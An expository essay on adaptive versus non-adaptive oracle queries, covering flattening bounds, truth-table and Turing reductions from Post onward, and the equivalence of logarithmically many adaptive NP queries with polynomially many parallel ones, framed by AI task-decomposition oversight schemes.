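# Adaptive and non-adaptive oracle queries, and what is lost when every sub-question is fixed in advance

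## What it means to fix every question in advance

Suppose an auditor must decide whether a group of forty companies is hiding a fraud, and can question an AI system that has access to all the accounts. The auditor can write the whole list of questions before seeing any answers, or ask one question at a time and use each answer to choose the next. An auditor who asks one at a time can start with "Which company made the largest unexplained transfer?" and then ask "Who approved the transfers at that company?" An auditor who writes the list first doesn't yet know which company to ask about, so to be safe must ask about approvals at all forty, which takes forty-one questions instead of two.

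Questions are *adaptive*, or sequential, when each may depend on the answers to earlier ones, and *non-adaptive*, or parallel, when the solver writes them all down before seeing any answer. Logicians and complexity theorists have compared the two since 1944. Depending on the kind of answerer, a fixed list sometimes works almost as well as adaptive questions and sometimes has to be exponentially longer. The comparison also bears on proposals for supervising AI systems, such as amplification and debate, that split a task too hard for a human judge into sub-questions.

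The non-profit Ought described one such scheme, factored cognition, in a 2018 talk. A worker gets a question and a short time to spend on it, such as fifteen minutes, and may pass sub-questions to other workers, who can do the same. Each worker sees only their own question and the answers to the sub-questions they asked. To multiply two large numbers, a worker asks for a few smaller products and adds them up. This is a *static decomposition*, because the worker can write every sub-question before anyone answers one. Ought's last example is a *dynamic decomposition*, where the choice of sub-questions depends on earlier answers. The worker first asks what approach to take to the problem, then asks for the result of carrying out that approach. Ought's workers can refer to an earlier answer by a pointer, so the wording of the follow-up ("execute approach #2") could be written in advance. The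 question is still adaptive, because its content depends on the earlier answer, which the worker who receives it needs in order to know what to do.

The theory replaces the AI system, or the worker, with an *oracle*, an idealised answerer that replies correctly, in one step, to any question of a stated kind. A *query* is one question put to an oracle. A *round* is a batch of parallel queries, and later batches may depend on the answers to earlier ones. A non-adaptive solver asks all its queries in a single round, while a fully adaptive solver asks one query per round. An oracle has no memory, so its answer to a question doesn't depend on what else the solver has asked. Human experts and language models may make mistakes, and their answers may be affected by the other questions they are asked.

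### A number between 1 and 1,024

Suppose the oracle holds a secret whole number from 1 to 1,024 and answers yes or no. If it accepts any yes-or-no question about the number, adaptivity doesn't help. The secret minus 1 can be written with ten binary digits, so the solver can prepare ten questions in advance, each asking whether a particular digit is a 1. Nine questions would not be enough, even if chosen adaptively, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible patterns and there are 1,024 numbers to tell apart.

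If the oracle accepts only questions of the form "is the number at least t?", an adaptive solver still needs just ten, because it can halve the range each time. For the secret 700, the thresholds and answers are: 513, yes; 769, no; 641, yes; 705, no; 673, yes; 689, yes; 697, yes; 701, no; 699, yes; 700, yes. Only 700 is left. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answers are 1010111011, which is 699 in binary, so the solver has learned the same ten digits that the unrestricted oracle would have given all at once. But here the solver had to know the earlier digits to choose the threshold that reveals the next one.

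A solver that fixes its list of thresholds in advance must include every threshold from 2 to 1,024. If it leaves out 700, for example, it cannot tell the secrets 699 and 700 apart, because every other threshold gives the same answer for both. The list therefore needs 1,023 questions, while the adaptive solver asked ten.

The two games have the same secret, the same number of possibilities, and the same amount of information in an answer. They differ only in which questions are permitted, so a claim about how much adaptivity helps is incomplete without specifying which questions the answerer accepts. For example, asking whether the last binary digit of the secret is 1 is a valid yes-or-no question, but expressing it in terms of thresholds means asking whether the number falls in one of 512 separate places.

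### Flattening an adaptive solver

The figure 1,023 is also the worst that can happen to a solver who asks ten adaptive yes-or-no questions, whatever the oracle. Consider any solver who asks k of them. The first question is the same every time, since no answer has come in yet. The second can take at most two forms, one for each answer to the first, and the third at most four. Question number i can take at most 2^(i−1) forms. The total number of different questions that the solver could ever reach is at most

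1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1.

So the solver can put all of them on one list. When the answers arrive, the solver looks up the answer to the first question, sees which second question it would have led to, looks up the answer to that, and carries on down the branch to the end. Most of the list turns out to have been unnecessary. Buhrman and van Dam, in *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity*, call this simulation trivial, and it is, but a good deal of the subject consists in finding out when one can beat it. (For the class of oracles called NP, introduced below, they also record a converse: k adaptive queries can do the work of 2^k − 1 parallel ones when the solver wants a yes or a no.)

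With longer answers the tree of possible questions branches faster. An answer of b bits has 2^b possible values, so the solver can reach at most

1 + 2^b + 2^(2b) + … + 2^(b(k−1)) = (2^(bk) − 1)/(2^b − 1)

different questions. Five yes-or-no questions (k = 5, b = 1) flatten to 31, which an auditor could write out in an afternoon. Five questions with ten-bit answers, each a choice among 1,024 possibilities, flatten to 1,100,586,419,201, or about 1.1 trillion. And ten bits is very little. A sentence of 125 characters, at eight bits a character, has 1,000 bits, and a solver who asks just two questions with answers of that length faces a flattened list of 1 + 2^1000. Nobody will ever write that list, although of course most strings of 125 characters are not sensible answers to anything, and many sensible answers would lead to the same follow-up.

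The bound is only an upper limit, because it counts every branch of the tree as if it led to a new question. When branches share questions, as in the game with binary digits, the list can be far shorter, down to k questions. Its length depends on how many different follow-up questions the possible answers lead to.

The argument also depends on the idealisations. The solver must toss any coins before writing the list, so that the tree stays fixed. The oracle must have no memory, or its answer to a question on the list could differ from the one it would have given in sequence. It must also reply sensibly to questions from branches that the true answers rule out. The auditor's list meets this last condition because somebody approved the transfers at all forty companies, but a question like "Why did company 17 conceal the loan?" has no sensible answer if there was no loan.

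### Questions, rounds and the solver's own work

Flattening reduces the use of one resource but increases the use of another. Results are easy to misread unless three quantities are kept separate: the number of questions the solver asks, the number of rounds it waits through, and the amount of work it does alone in composing questions and drawing conclusions.

In the threshold game, the solver can use anywhere from one round to ten, and using fewer rounds takes more questions. With two rounds, the solver can first ask about 31 evenly spaced thresholds, which cut the 1,024 numbers into 32 blocks of 32, and then about 31 more inside the right block. With five rounds, the solver can ask about three thresholds per round, cutting the remaining range into quarters each time.

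| Rounds | Questions per round | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Each total is the smallest number of questions guaranteed to find the secret in that many rounds. Most of the reduction comes from adding a second round, which removes 961 of the 1,023 questions. The best row depends on whether time or the number of questions matters more. If each answer takes an hour and the oracle can work on any number of questions at once, the single round of 1,023 finishes in one hour, while the adaptive solver needs ten. If the oracle is an expert who charges by the question, the adaptive solver is cheaper because it asks only ten.

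The solver's own work is what people most often forget to count. In the one-round threshold game, the solver only has to count the yes answers and add one to get the secret. In general, though, a flattened solver has to work out what the adaptive solver would have asked after every possible run of answers, which for fifty yes-or-no questions means a list of about 1.1 quadrillion entries. A solver with unlimited time can also answer many hard questions by exhaustive search, without an oracle, so the number of queries measures the need for help only if the solver's own effort is limited.

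### Polynomial time, NP and SAT

Complexity theory normally limits a solver to *polynomial time*, meaning at most n^c + c steps on an input of length n, for some constant c. Theorists treat this as the dividing line between feasible and infeasible computation, which is a generous standard. An adaptive solver that asks 3 log₂ n yes-or-no questions can be replaced by one that asks a fixed list of every question the first might reach. That list has fewer than n^3 questions, which is within a polynomial limit, so in theory the solver loses nothing essential by fixing its questions in advance, whatever the oracle. For n = 1,024, though, the list has about a billion questions instead of thirty. If the adaptive solver asks n questions, the list can have as many as 2^n − 1, which exceeds every polynomial limit for large enough n, so the same argument no longer applies.

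*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a social network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another is in NP. The list of 300 names is the proof, and it is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find it that is much faster than trying all the groups. *SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is satisfiable because it is true when x is true and y is false. It becomes unsatisfiable if we add "and (x or not y) and (not x or y)".

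SAT is the standard hardest problem in NP, because a polynomial-time translation turns any question in NP into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. An oracle for SAT can therefore be used to answer any question in NP, but it returns only yes or no, not a satisfying assignment. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a method for solving SAT without an oracle. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) for formulas with n variables and clauses of bounded size. This is smaller than 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0 once n is large enough, but still far larger than any polynomial.

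As of December 2026, nobody has settled whether P equals NP. Fortnow believes that they differ but expects no proof in his lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in late November that a proof of P ≠ NP felt "not far", as Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

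### Two kinds of reduction

A reduction solves one problem using an oracle for another. Hemaspaandra and Thakur (2006), in *Query-Monotonic Turing Reductions*, give the usual polynomial-time definitions. A *Turing reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that decides A by making adaptive queries to an oracle for B. A *truth-table reduction* uses two polynomial-time procedures. The first reads the input x and writes out the whole list of queries q₁, …, q_m. The second reads x and the m answers, then decides whether x belongs to A. Because the first procedure runs in polynomial time, m is at most polynomial in the length of x.

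Every truth-table reduction is also a Turing reduction, since an adaptive solver can choose to ask a fixed list of questions. The converse fails, as the guessing game shows. Let the oracle hold, for each n, a secret number between 1 and 2^n, and let it answer only threshold questions. The problem is to decide whether the n-th secret is odd, given n written as a string of n ones. A Turing reduction finds the secret by halving, with n queries. A truth-table reduction can list only polynomially many thresholds, far fewer than 2^n − 1 once n is large, so some two neighbouring numbers produce the same answers to every question on the list. The reduction then gives the same output for both, although one is odd and the other even, and we can choose the one it gets wrong as the secret. To defeat all of the infinitely many truth-table reductions, we number them and make each fail at its own value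 of n, spacing these values widely enough that later secrets do not affect earlier failures. Hemaspaandra and Thakur proved the stronger result that the gap remains even if the adaptive solver has to make each query strictly longer than the one before.

This proof uses an artificial oracle built to defeat fixed lists, so it does not show whether fixed lists are weak against SAT or any other natural problem.

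Logicians have drawn the same distinction for questions in ordinary language. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, call a reduction static, or "flat", if the form of each auxiliary question does not depend on the answers to the others. They require that the main question have a true answer exactly when all the auxiliary ones do, that every combination of answers entail an answer to the main question, and that no auxiliary question have more possible answers than the main one. "Who is John: a teacher, a scholar, or a clerk?" reduces in this way to three yes-or-no questions, one for each occupation, provided that "none of these" counts as an answer. Andrzej Wiśniewski's *erotetic search scenarios* ("erotetic" means concerning questions) are the dynamic counterpart: trees of conditional instructions about which question to ask and when. In the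 example from Wiśniewski's *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios* (2017), a man named Andrew has left for Paris, London or Rome. If he flew by Air France he went to Paris, if he did not he cannot have gone to Rome, and he went to London exactly when he flew by BA or Ryanair. The scenario therefore begins by asking about Air France. A yes gives the answer, and a no leads to a question about BA and then, if necessary, one about Ryanair. The longest branch has three queries, for which the flattening bound allows seven different questions, but this tree contains only three, and a fixed list of those three always gives the answer. Branching here only avoids some unnecessary questions. Hamami (2010), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics*, builds static and dynamic decomposition into a formal model of inquiry, in which the questions of a static decomposition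 may come in any order. These definitions of static reduction let the inquirer draw any conclusion the answers entail, however long the derivation, whereas a truth-table reduction has to reach its conclusion in polynomial time.

### Why so many results are conditional

With SAT as the oracle, Turing reductions solve the class of problems called P^NP, and truth-table reductions solve the class called Θ₂ᵖ (theta-two). Nobody has proved whether the first class is larger. A proof that they differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a solver could do the oracle's work itself in polynomial time and both classes would shrink to P. So nobody can expect an unconditional separation before P versus NP is settled, and theorists use two substitutes instead.

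One way to argue against a surprising saving in queries is to show that it would have a consequence few people believe. The usual consequence concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P at level 0. Each further level consists of the problems that NP-style proofs can settle when the proof checker may consult an oracle for the level below. Level 1 is NP, and level 2 is NP with an oracle for SAT. If two neighbouring levels coincide, every higher level coincides with them too, and theorists say that the hierarchy collapses. Many of them conjecture that it does not. Buhrman and van Dam cite a result that the hierarchy would collapse if one query to an NP oracle could always replace two parallel ones. The strength of such evidence depends on how firmly one believes the conjecture.

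The other substitute is a *black-box* (or relativized) result, a theorem about solvers that can query an unknown function or oracle but cannot inspect how it works. Such results can often be proved outright, by arguments like the one about odd and even secrets, but they can also mislead. Some oracles make P equal to NP and others make the two differ, so, as Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), no proof technique that works equally well in the presence of every oracle can settle whether P equals NP. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and IP is the class in which a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a randomised checker of every yes answer by dialogue. BQP lies inside IP, but Adam Bouland and four colleagues have constructed an oracle that makes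 this inclusion fail when all the machines involved may query it, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). A black-box gap between adaptive and non-adaptive queries may mislead in the same way. The 1,023 questions of the threshold game are necessary for a solver who can only ask about thresholds, but a solver who could read the oracle's memory would not need to ask any.

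## 1944–1975: two kinds of reduction are told apart

Truth-table reductions began as a tool for comparing unsolvable problems. In *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, Post (1944) studied *recursively enumerable* sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose members a mechanical procedure can print one after another, in any order and perhaps for ever. We can confirm that 12 belongs to such a set by waiting for the procedure to print it, but if 12 does not belong, waiting may never reveal that. For some of these sets, no procedure can decide correctly for every number whether it belongs.

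One recursively enumerable set, which Post called the complete set K, is as hard as any other, since a solver with an oracle for K can decide every recursively enumerable set. Post asked whether some recursively enumerable set is undecidable but still too weak, as an oracle, to decide K. The question mattered in practice because mathematicians proved new problems unsolvable by reducing known unsolvable problems to them, and this method would not be fully general if such intermediate sets existed.

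### Post's tables

Post could not answer the question for reductions in general, so he tried restricted ones. In a *many-one* reduction, the solver computes a single number from its input, asks the oracle about that number, and returns the oracle's answer as its own. In a *truth-table* reduction, the solver computes a finite list of k numbers and a table with 2^k rows, one for each possible pattern of answers, and each row marks the input as in or out.

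Post built a recursively enumerable set that contains all the numbers from 2^n + 1 to 2^(n+1) if n is in K, and misses at least one of them if it is not. To decide whether 3 is in K, a solver asks about the eight numbers from 9 to 16 and says yes if all eight answers are yes. The list of questions grows with n, as it must, because Post had proved that K cannot be reduced to a set of this type using tables of bounded size.

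Post then found sets to which K does not reduce, however long the fixed list of questions. A *hyper-simple* set is recursively enumerable and leaves out infinitely many numbers, but no procedure can print an endless series of non-overlapping finite lists that each contain at least one of the omitted numbers. Post showed how to extract such a series from any truth-table reduction of K to a recursively enumerable set. So K does not truth-table reduce to any hyper-simple set, and Post had the intermediate problem he wanted, though only for reductions that fix their questions in advance.

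Alan Turing's oracle machines, from a 1939 paper, are less restricted. Post pointed out that after the first query, each number a machine queries generally depends on the earlier answers. When Post tried to extend his proof to these machines, one step failed. He could still generate a finite list containing at least one number outside the set, but he could not tell when the list was complete. This left him, in his words, "completely on the fence".

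### An unsolvable problem that needs adaptive questions

Hyper-simple sets did not settle Post's question, because some of them are strong enough to decide K when the solver may adapt. Even Post's own example is ambiguous. Jockusch and Soare, in *Post's problem and his hypersimple set*, showed that it may or may not be strong enough, depending on how one numbers the recursively enumerable sets, which Post had left unspecified. (Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik found true intermediate sets in the 1950s by another method.)

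James Dekker's 1954 construction shows the difference between the two reductions most clearly. Suppose a machine prints every member of K exactly once, in no particular order. A stage of the printout is *overtaken* if a smaller number appears later. If the printout begins 7, 3, 9, 4, 12, then stage 1 is overtaken because 3 comes after 7, and stage 3 is overtaken because 4 comes after 9. Given a stage, the oracle reports whether it is overtaken.

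To find out whether 5 is in K, the solver goes through the stages in order, skipping those where the machine printed 5 or less. At each of the others, it asks whether the machine will later print a smaller number, and it stops at the first no. Every number after that stage is larger than the one printed there, and so larger than 5. If the machine has not printed 5 by then, it never will. The solver will eventually get a no, because at any point in the printout, the smallest number still to come cannot be followed by a smaller one.

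The set of overtaken stages is hyper-simple, so by Post's theorem no truth-table reduction can decide K from it. Suppose it were not hyper-simple. Then a procedure could print non-overlapping lists of stages, each containing at least one stage that is never overtaken. At most five stages show a number from 1 to 5, so among any six lists, at least one contains only stages that show larger numbers. One of those stages is never overtaken, so 5 cannot appear after it. We could therefore run the machine to the last stage on that list and check whether 5 had appeared. The same method works for any number, so it would decide K without an oracle, which is impossible.

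The adaptive solver in this example could list its questions in order before it starts, because it uses the answers only to decide when to stop.

### Halting whatever the oracle says

If the oracle wrongly answered yes every time, Dekker's solver would search forever. When time is unlimited, the two kinds of reduction differ only in whether halting is guaranteed even when the oracle is wrong. One problem truth-table reduces to another exactly when some Turing reduction between them halts on every input, whatever the oracle answers. Logicians usually credit this result to Anil Nerode.

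One direction is immediate, since a solver that asks a finite list of questions and looks up a row in a table always halts. For the other direction, the solver converts the tree of its possible runs on a given input into a table, which it can do as long as the tree is finite. Every branch ends, because the solver halts whatever answers it receives. The whole tree must then be finite, because in an infinite tree we could start at the top and keep stepping into a half that was still infinite, tracing a branch that never ended.

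A computable limit on running time guarantees this, because the solver can stop when it reaches the limit. In *Relativization of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, Lynch, Meyer and Fischer proved that truth-table reducibility is one of the reducibilities determined by limits on computing resources.

Every polynomial-time solver has a limit of this kind, so every polynomial-time Turing reduction is also a truth-table reduction by Post's definition, though its list may be exponentially long. When Richard Ladner, Nancy Lynch and Alan Selman brought the distinction into complexity theory in 1975, they therefore had to require that writing the list and combining the answers also take only polynomial time. In their setting, the two reductions differ in the length of the list, whereas for Post they differed in whether the solver could determine that the list was finished.

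They also could not keep Post's tables. A full table for 20 questions has 1,048,576 rows, even when the rule is just "say yes if all 20 answers are yes", which takes a circuit of 19 gates. With full tables, a polynomial-time solver would be limited to about log n questions. In *On Truth-Table Reducibility to SAT and the Difference Hierarchy over NP*, Buss and Hay (1987) distinguish versions of the reduction that describe the rule by a circuit, a formula or a full table. The 1975 definition is equivalent to the circuit version.

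Ladner, Lynch and Selman compared four polynomial-time reductions: many-one, truth-table with a bounded number of questions, truth-table, and Turing. According to Pavan and Selman's *Separation of NP-completeness Notions* (2001), the three researchers proved that each reduction is strictly more powerful than the one before it. Their proof used problems in E, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(cn) for some constant c.

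### Following a path

A search problem on a binary tree of depth n, with a hidden bit at every node, shows how such a separation works. A path starts at the root and goes to the left child if the current node's bit is 0 and to the right child if it is 1, until it reaches a leaf. The output is the bit at that leaf. An adaptive solver asks for the n + 1 bits along the path.

A fixed list has to include every node. If it omits one, an adversary can choose the bits so that the path leads to that node. If the missing node is a leaf, flipping its bit changes the correct output but none of the answers on the list. If it is higher up, the adversary puts 0 at every leaf in its left subtree and 1 at every leaf in its right subtree, so the missing bit again decides the output. For n = 20, the adaptive solver needs 21 questions and the fixed list needs 2,097,151, which is exactly the flattening bound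 for 21 questions.

Letting the solver toss coins helps only a little. If all the bits are random, the path ends at a random leaf, and a solver whose list omits that leaf can only guess the output. To be right two-thirds of the time, the solver needs a list that includes on average at least a third of the leaves, which is about 350,000 for n = 20.

This becomes a separation of reductions if the oracle holds one tree of each depth and the problem is to decide whether the path in the n-th tree ends at a 1, with n written as a string of n ones. The diagonal argument for the odd and even secrets carries over. Each truth-table reduction gets its own depth n, large enough that the reduction has no time to list all 2^n leaves. The path in that tree leads to a leaf the reduction does not list, and that leaf holds the opposite of the bit the reduction outputs. Building the tree requires simulating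 one polynomial-time procedure and searching through 2^n leaves, which can be done in exponential time if the chosen depths are far enough apart that the earlier trees can be rebuilt quickly. Both the problem and its oracle therefore lie in E.

### Do the two reductions give different NP-complete problems?

A problem in NP is complete under a given kind of reduction if every problem in NP reduces to it by a reduction of that kind. SAT is complete even under many-one reductions. Ladner, Lynch and Selman conjectured that if P ≠ NP, then Turing and many-one reductions differ somewhere within NP. A further question is whether they also produce different complete problems. Pavan and Selman remarked in 2001 that nobody had found an NP-complete problem whose completeness proof required more than a many-one reduction.

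Osamu Watanabe proved in 1987, with no assumptions, that Turing and truth-table completeness differ for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Separating them for NP needs an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem in NP with at least one yes instance and one no instance would be complete under both reductions.

Jack Lutz and Elvira Mayordomo gave the first evidence in 1996. They assumed that NP does not have "p-measure zero", which means roughly that no single efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money on every problem in NP by predicting its answers. It follows that some problem is complete under truth-table reductions with three questions but not under many-one reductions. Klaus Ambos-Spies and Levke Bentzien later used a weaker assumption to separate nearly all the completeness notions that allow a bounded number of questions.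 These results compare fixed lists of different lengths and do not involve adaptivity.

Pavan and Selman were the first to give evidence that adaptivity matters. Their Hypothesis H concerns an endless series of puzzles, one for each size n, each with exactly one solution, a_n, which a computer can check in polynomial time. It states that no polynomial-time program solves infinitely many of the puzzles, and that for some ε > 0 no program running in time 2^(n^ε) solves them all. From the puzzles they build a problem in NP that accepts two types of question:

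- A *threshold question* asks whether a given string comes before the infinite string a₁a₂a₃… in dictionary order.
- A *locked question* consists of a formula of length n and a password. The answer is yes if the formula is satisfiable and the password is a_n.

An adaptive solver can find a_n by halving, as in the guessing game, and then ask one locked question about its formula. The problem is therefore Turing-complete.

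Suppose it were also complete under truth-table reductions. Since finding the individual bits of a_n is a problem in NP, some truth-table reduction would compute them. If, for infinitely many n, the list this reduction produces for size n contains the correct password for a puzzle of size at least n^ε, then a polynomial-time program can solve infinitely many puzzles by reading passwords off the lists, which contradicts H.

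If that happens only finitely often, then almost all the lists contain correct passwords only for formulas shorter than n^ε, and a program can settle those by exhaustive search in time about 2^(n^ε). The program can detect a wrong password because solutions are easy to check. Only the threshold questions remain, and m of them have only m + 1 possible patterns of answers. The program computes a candidate for a_n from each pattern and checks it. This solves all the puzzles, which again contradicts H.

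Hypothesis H is strong. Cryptographers usually assume that randomly chosen puzzles are hard, whereas H fixes one puzzle of each size and requires almost all of them to be hard for any given polynomial-time program. Pavan and Selman used a weaker assumption to show that the two reductions differ somewhere within NP. They assumed only that some problem outside P has inputs made of a single repeated symbol and exactly one short proof for every yes answer. Later separations, such as the one in *Collapsing and Separating Completeness Notions*, compare Turing with many-one completeness, so they do not show whether the extra power comes from adapting the questions or just from asking more than one.

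### Circuit minimisation

The type of reduction has also mattered for a much older natural problem, the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP). Given a number s and the complete table of values of a function on n bits, the task is to decide whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function. MCSP is in NP, but researchers have tried and failed since at least the 1970s to prove it NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it. Hirahara and Watanabe, in *Limits of Minimum Circuit Size Problem as Oracle*, cite as one reason that a proof by polynomial-time many-one reduction would also settle a major open question, by showing that fast randomised algorithms that never err cannot solve every problem in EXP. They also give evidence that existing techniques would not succeed even with Turing reductions.

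According to *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026), Shuichi Hirahara and Rahul Ilango showed in 2025 that MCSP is NP-hard under non-adaptive Turing reductions, which fix all their questions in advance. This holds even if the oracle only has to distinguish functions with small circuits from functions that need circuits larger by a constant factor. The reduction takes quasipolynomial time, somewhat more than polynomial, and the proof needs three assumptions. The first is cryptographic and concerns proofs that do not reveal which of several possible solutions the prover used. The second is that short proofs of unsatisfiability do not exist in general, even for checkers with extra built-in information. The third is that some problems solvable with an NP oracle and such information need circuits of nearly the maximum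 size.

This left open whether a reduction could work with fewer assumptions, in polynomial time, and with a single question instead of the list. In June 2026, Goldberg and colleagues achieved all three for a variant called implicit MCSP, where the input is a circuit that produces the entries of the function's table in scrambled order. Their reduction is many-one and randomised. It assumes that a strong form of program obfuscation exists and that no proof system for logical tautologies is close to optimal. The second assumption guarantees that a suitable reduction exists but does not show how to construct it. Because implicit MCSP may be harder than MCSP, the result does not carry over, and whether a single question is enough for MCSP remains open.

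## 1983–1991: many parallel questions to NP equal a few sequential ones

The 1975 separations used oracles built for the purpose. When the oracle is SAT, adaptive questions have a much smaller advantage over a fixed list, and complexity theorists worked out the size of that advantage over the following decade and a half.

The first step came in *Two Remarks on the Power of Counting* (1982), in which Christos Papadimitriou and Stathis Zachos studied polynomial-time solvers that make only O(log n) adaptive queries to an NP oracle, meaning at most c log n for some constant c. They showed that all these queries can be replaced by one call to a stronger oracle, which counts proofs instead of just reporting whether one exists. Mark Krentel later studied the same solvers while classifying optimisation problems by the number of queries they need.

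A polynomial-time machine that asks an NP oracle logarithmically many adaptive queries can decide exactly the same problems as one that asks polynomially many queries fixed in advance, as in a truth-table reduction. Lane Hemachandra, Klaus Wagner (partly with Johannes Köbler and Uwe Schöning), and Buss and Hay all proved this in the late 1980s, and Wagner named the class Θ₂ᵖ.

### The census argument

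One half of the proof is flattening, which turns O(log n) adaptive queries into a fixed list of polynomial length.

For the other half, suppose that a truth-table reduction lists m formulas and has a rule for turning the m answers into a verdict. An adaptive solver with only about log m queries cannot ask about the formulas one by one. It asks about all of them together:

"Are at least i of these m formulas satisfiable?"

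This is a question in NP, because i satisfying assignments prove a yes answer, so the solver can put it to the SAT oracle. Binary search on i finds the exact number of satisfiable formulas, s, in at most ⌈log₂(m+1)⌉ queries. The solver then asks one more question:

"Are there s satisfiable formulas among the formulas such that the rule accepts when those s count as yes and the rest count as no?"

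This question is in NP too. Since exactly s formulas are satisfiable, any s formulas with satisfying assignments must be all the satisfiable ones, and the rest are unsatisfiable. The rule therefore receives the true answers, and the oracle's reply is the final result.

Suppose a rule for seven formulas, F₁ to F₇, accepts if the highest-numbered satisfiable formula has an odd number, and that F₁, F₂, F₄, F₅ and F₇ are satisfiable. The solver asks whether at least four are satisfiable (yes), at least six (no), and at least five (yes), so the count is five. In its fourth query, it asks whether there is a set of five satisfiable formulas that would make the rule accept. The only set of five satisfiable formulas has 7 as its highest number, so the answer is yes. This gives the solver the right verdict without identifying which five formulas are satisfiable.

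For a million formulas, the solver needs 21 queries instead of a million. But each of the 21 must contain the whole list of formulas, so the total length of the queries does not shrink.

### Beigel's mind changes

Beigel (1991) showed how to avoid the last query. Imagine a judge who first assumes that all the formulas are unsatisfiable, then receives satisfying assignments in batches. After each batch, the judge applies the rule again, counting as satisfiable only the formulas whose assignments have arrived. The verdict may change several times.

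Let c be the largest number of changes that any order of presentation can produce. Then the true verdict is the judge's first verdict, reversed c times. Suppose instead that an order produced c changes and left the judge with the wrong verdict. Handing over all the remaining assignments would give the judge the true answers and change the verdict once more, making c + 1 changes, which is impossible.

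The solver can find c by binary search, because "Can the verdict change at least i times?" is in NP. The proof is a list of the assignments in the order they should be presented.

In the example, the judge starts with "reject". An assignment for F₁ changes the verdict to "accept", one for F₂ changes it back, and one for F₅ changes it to "accept" again. The assignments for F₄ and F₇ then make no difference, and no other order produces more changes, so c is 3. The solver asks whether at least four changes are possible (no), at least two (yes), and at least three (yes). Reversing "reject" three times gives "accept", and the solver has used three queries instead of four.

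Each change requires at least one new formula, so with m formulas c lies between 0 and m. If m = 2^k − 1, there are 2^k possible values and k queries are enough. Flattening turns k adaptive queries into 2^k − 1 parallel ones, so for yes-or-no problems the match is exact: three adaptive queries to NP are worth seven parallel ones, and ten are worth 1,023. These are also the figures for the threshold game, and "at least i changes" is indeed a threshold question. (When the solver wants a string as its output and not a yes or a no, the match probably fails.)

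### What the argument needs from the oracle

None of this works for oracles in general. Suppose an oracle holds seven unrelated bits and reveals one per query, and a solver must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. The solver has to read all seven bits, adaptively or not, because any unread bit could reverse the answer. Asking whether at least four of the bits are 1 would help, but this oracle does not accept such questions.

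These questions are in NP because their yes answers have checkable proofs, and several proofs can be bundled into one. No one knows how to find such proofs for the no answers, but the count makes them unnecessary. Once the solver knows that exactly five of the seven formulas are satisfiable, proofs for those five show that the other two are not. The count has to be exact. If the solver used a count of four instead, any four of the five satisfiable formulas would pass the test in the last query, and some of those sets might lead to the wrong verdict.

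Chang and Kadin (1992), in *On Computing Boolean Connectives of Characteristic Functions*, identified the property that Beigel's argument uses, which is that "x and y are both yes instances" and "x or y is a yes instance" can each be translated into a single question for the same oracle. Every NP-complete problem has this property. So does graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes, although it is probably not NP-complete. With a graph isomorphism oracle, k adaptive queries therefore also have exactly the same power as 2^k − 1 parallel ones.

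The count can also fail because some questions have no correct answer. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the proofs are quantum states and a quantum computer checks them. A typical QMA question asks whether the lowest possible energy of a physical system is below one bound or above a second, higher bound, with a promise that it is not between them. If a solver asks about a system that breaks this promise, the oracle may give either answer, and may give a different one next time. The number of yes answers can then change during a binary search for it.

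Gharibian, Piddock and Yirka (2019), in *Oracle complexity classes and local measurements on physical Hamiltonians*, nevertheless proved that polynomially many parallel queries to QMA can decide the same problems as O(log n) adaptive ones. They avoided the count by using the problem of predicting the result of a measurement on a physical system in its lowest-energy state. Andris Ambainis had shown that O(log n) adaptive queries solve this problem, and Gharibian and colleagues showed that it is at least as hard as any problem that parallel queries can decide.

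### Several rounds of parallel questions

Buss and Hay proved that a polynomial-time solver gains no power from asking SAT queries in k parallel rounds instead of one, for any fixed k. Even if it reads the answers to each batch before writing the next, it can decide only problems in Θ₂ᵖ, the class that a single round can already decide.

Their proof counts the yes answers in each round. Suppose we run the two-round solver with a collection of satisfying assignments in place of the oracle. The solver treats a formula as satisfiable if some assignment in the collection satisfies it, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. We record the two counts as a pair, such as (40, 12).

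A wrong answer in the first round can only be a missed yes, so it lowers the first number. It may also lead the solver to write the wrong questions for the second round, and these might produce more yes answers than the right ones would have. We therefore compare pairs by the first number and use the second only to break ties, so a run with 39 and 90 ranks below one with 40 and 12. The true run then gives the highest pair that any collection can produce. This is because a collection with every first-round answer right also leads to the right second-round questions, where a wrong answer again only lowers the number. The same reasoning works for k rounds, with lists of k numbers.

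A one-round solver can therefore ask, for every possible pair, whether some collection of assignments produces that pair and makes the two-round solver accept, and whether some collection produces a higher pair. It accepts if, for some pair, the first answer is yes and the second is no. With 100 queries in each of two rounds, there are 101² = 10,201 pairs and two questions for each. The one-round solver can write all 20,402 questions in advance.

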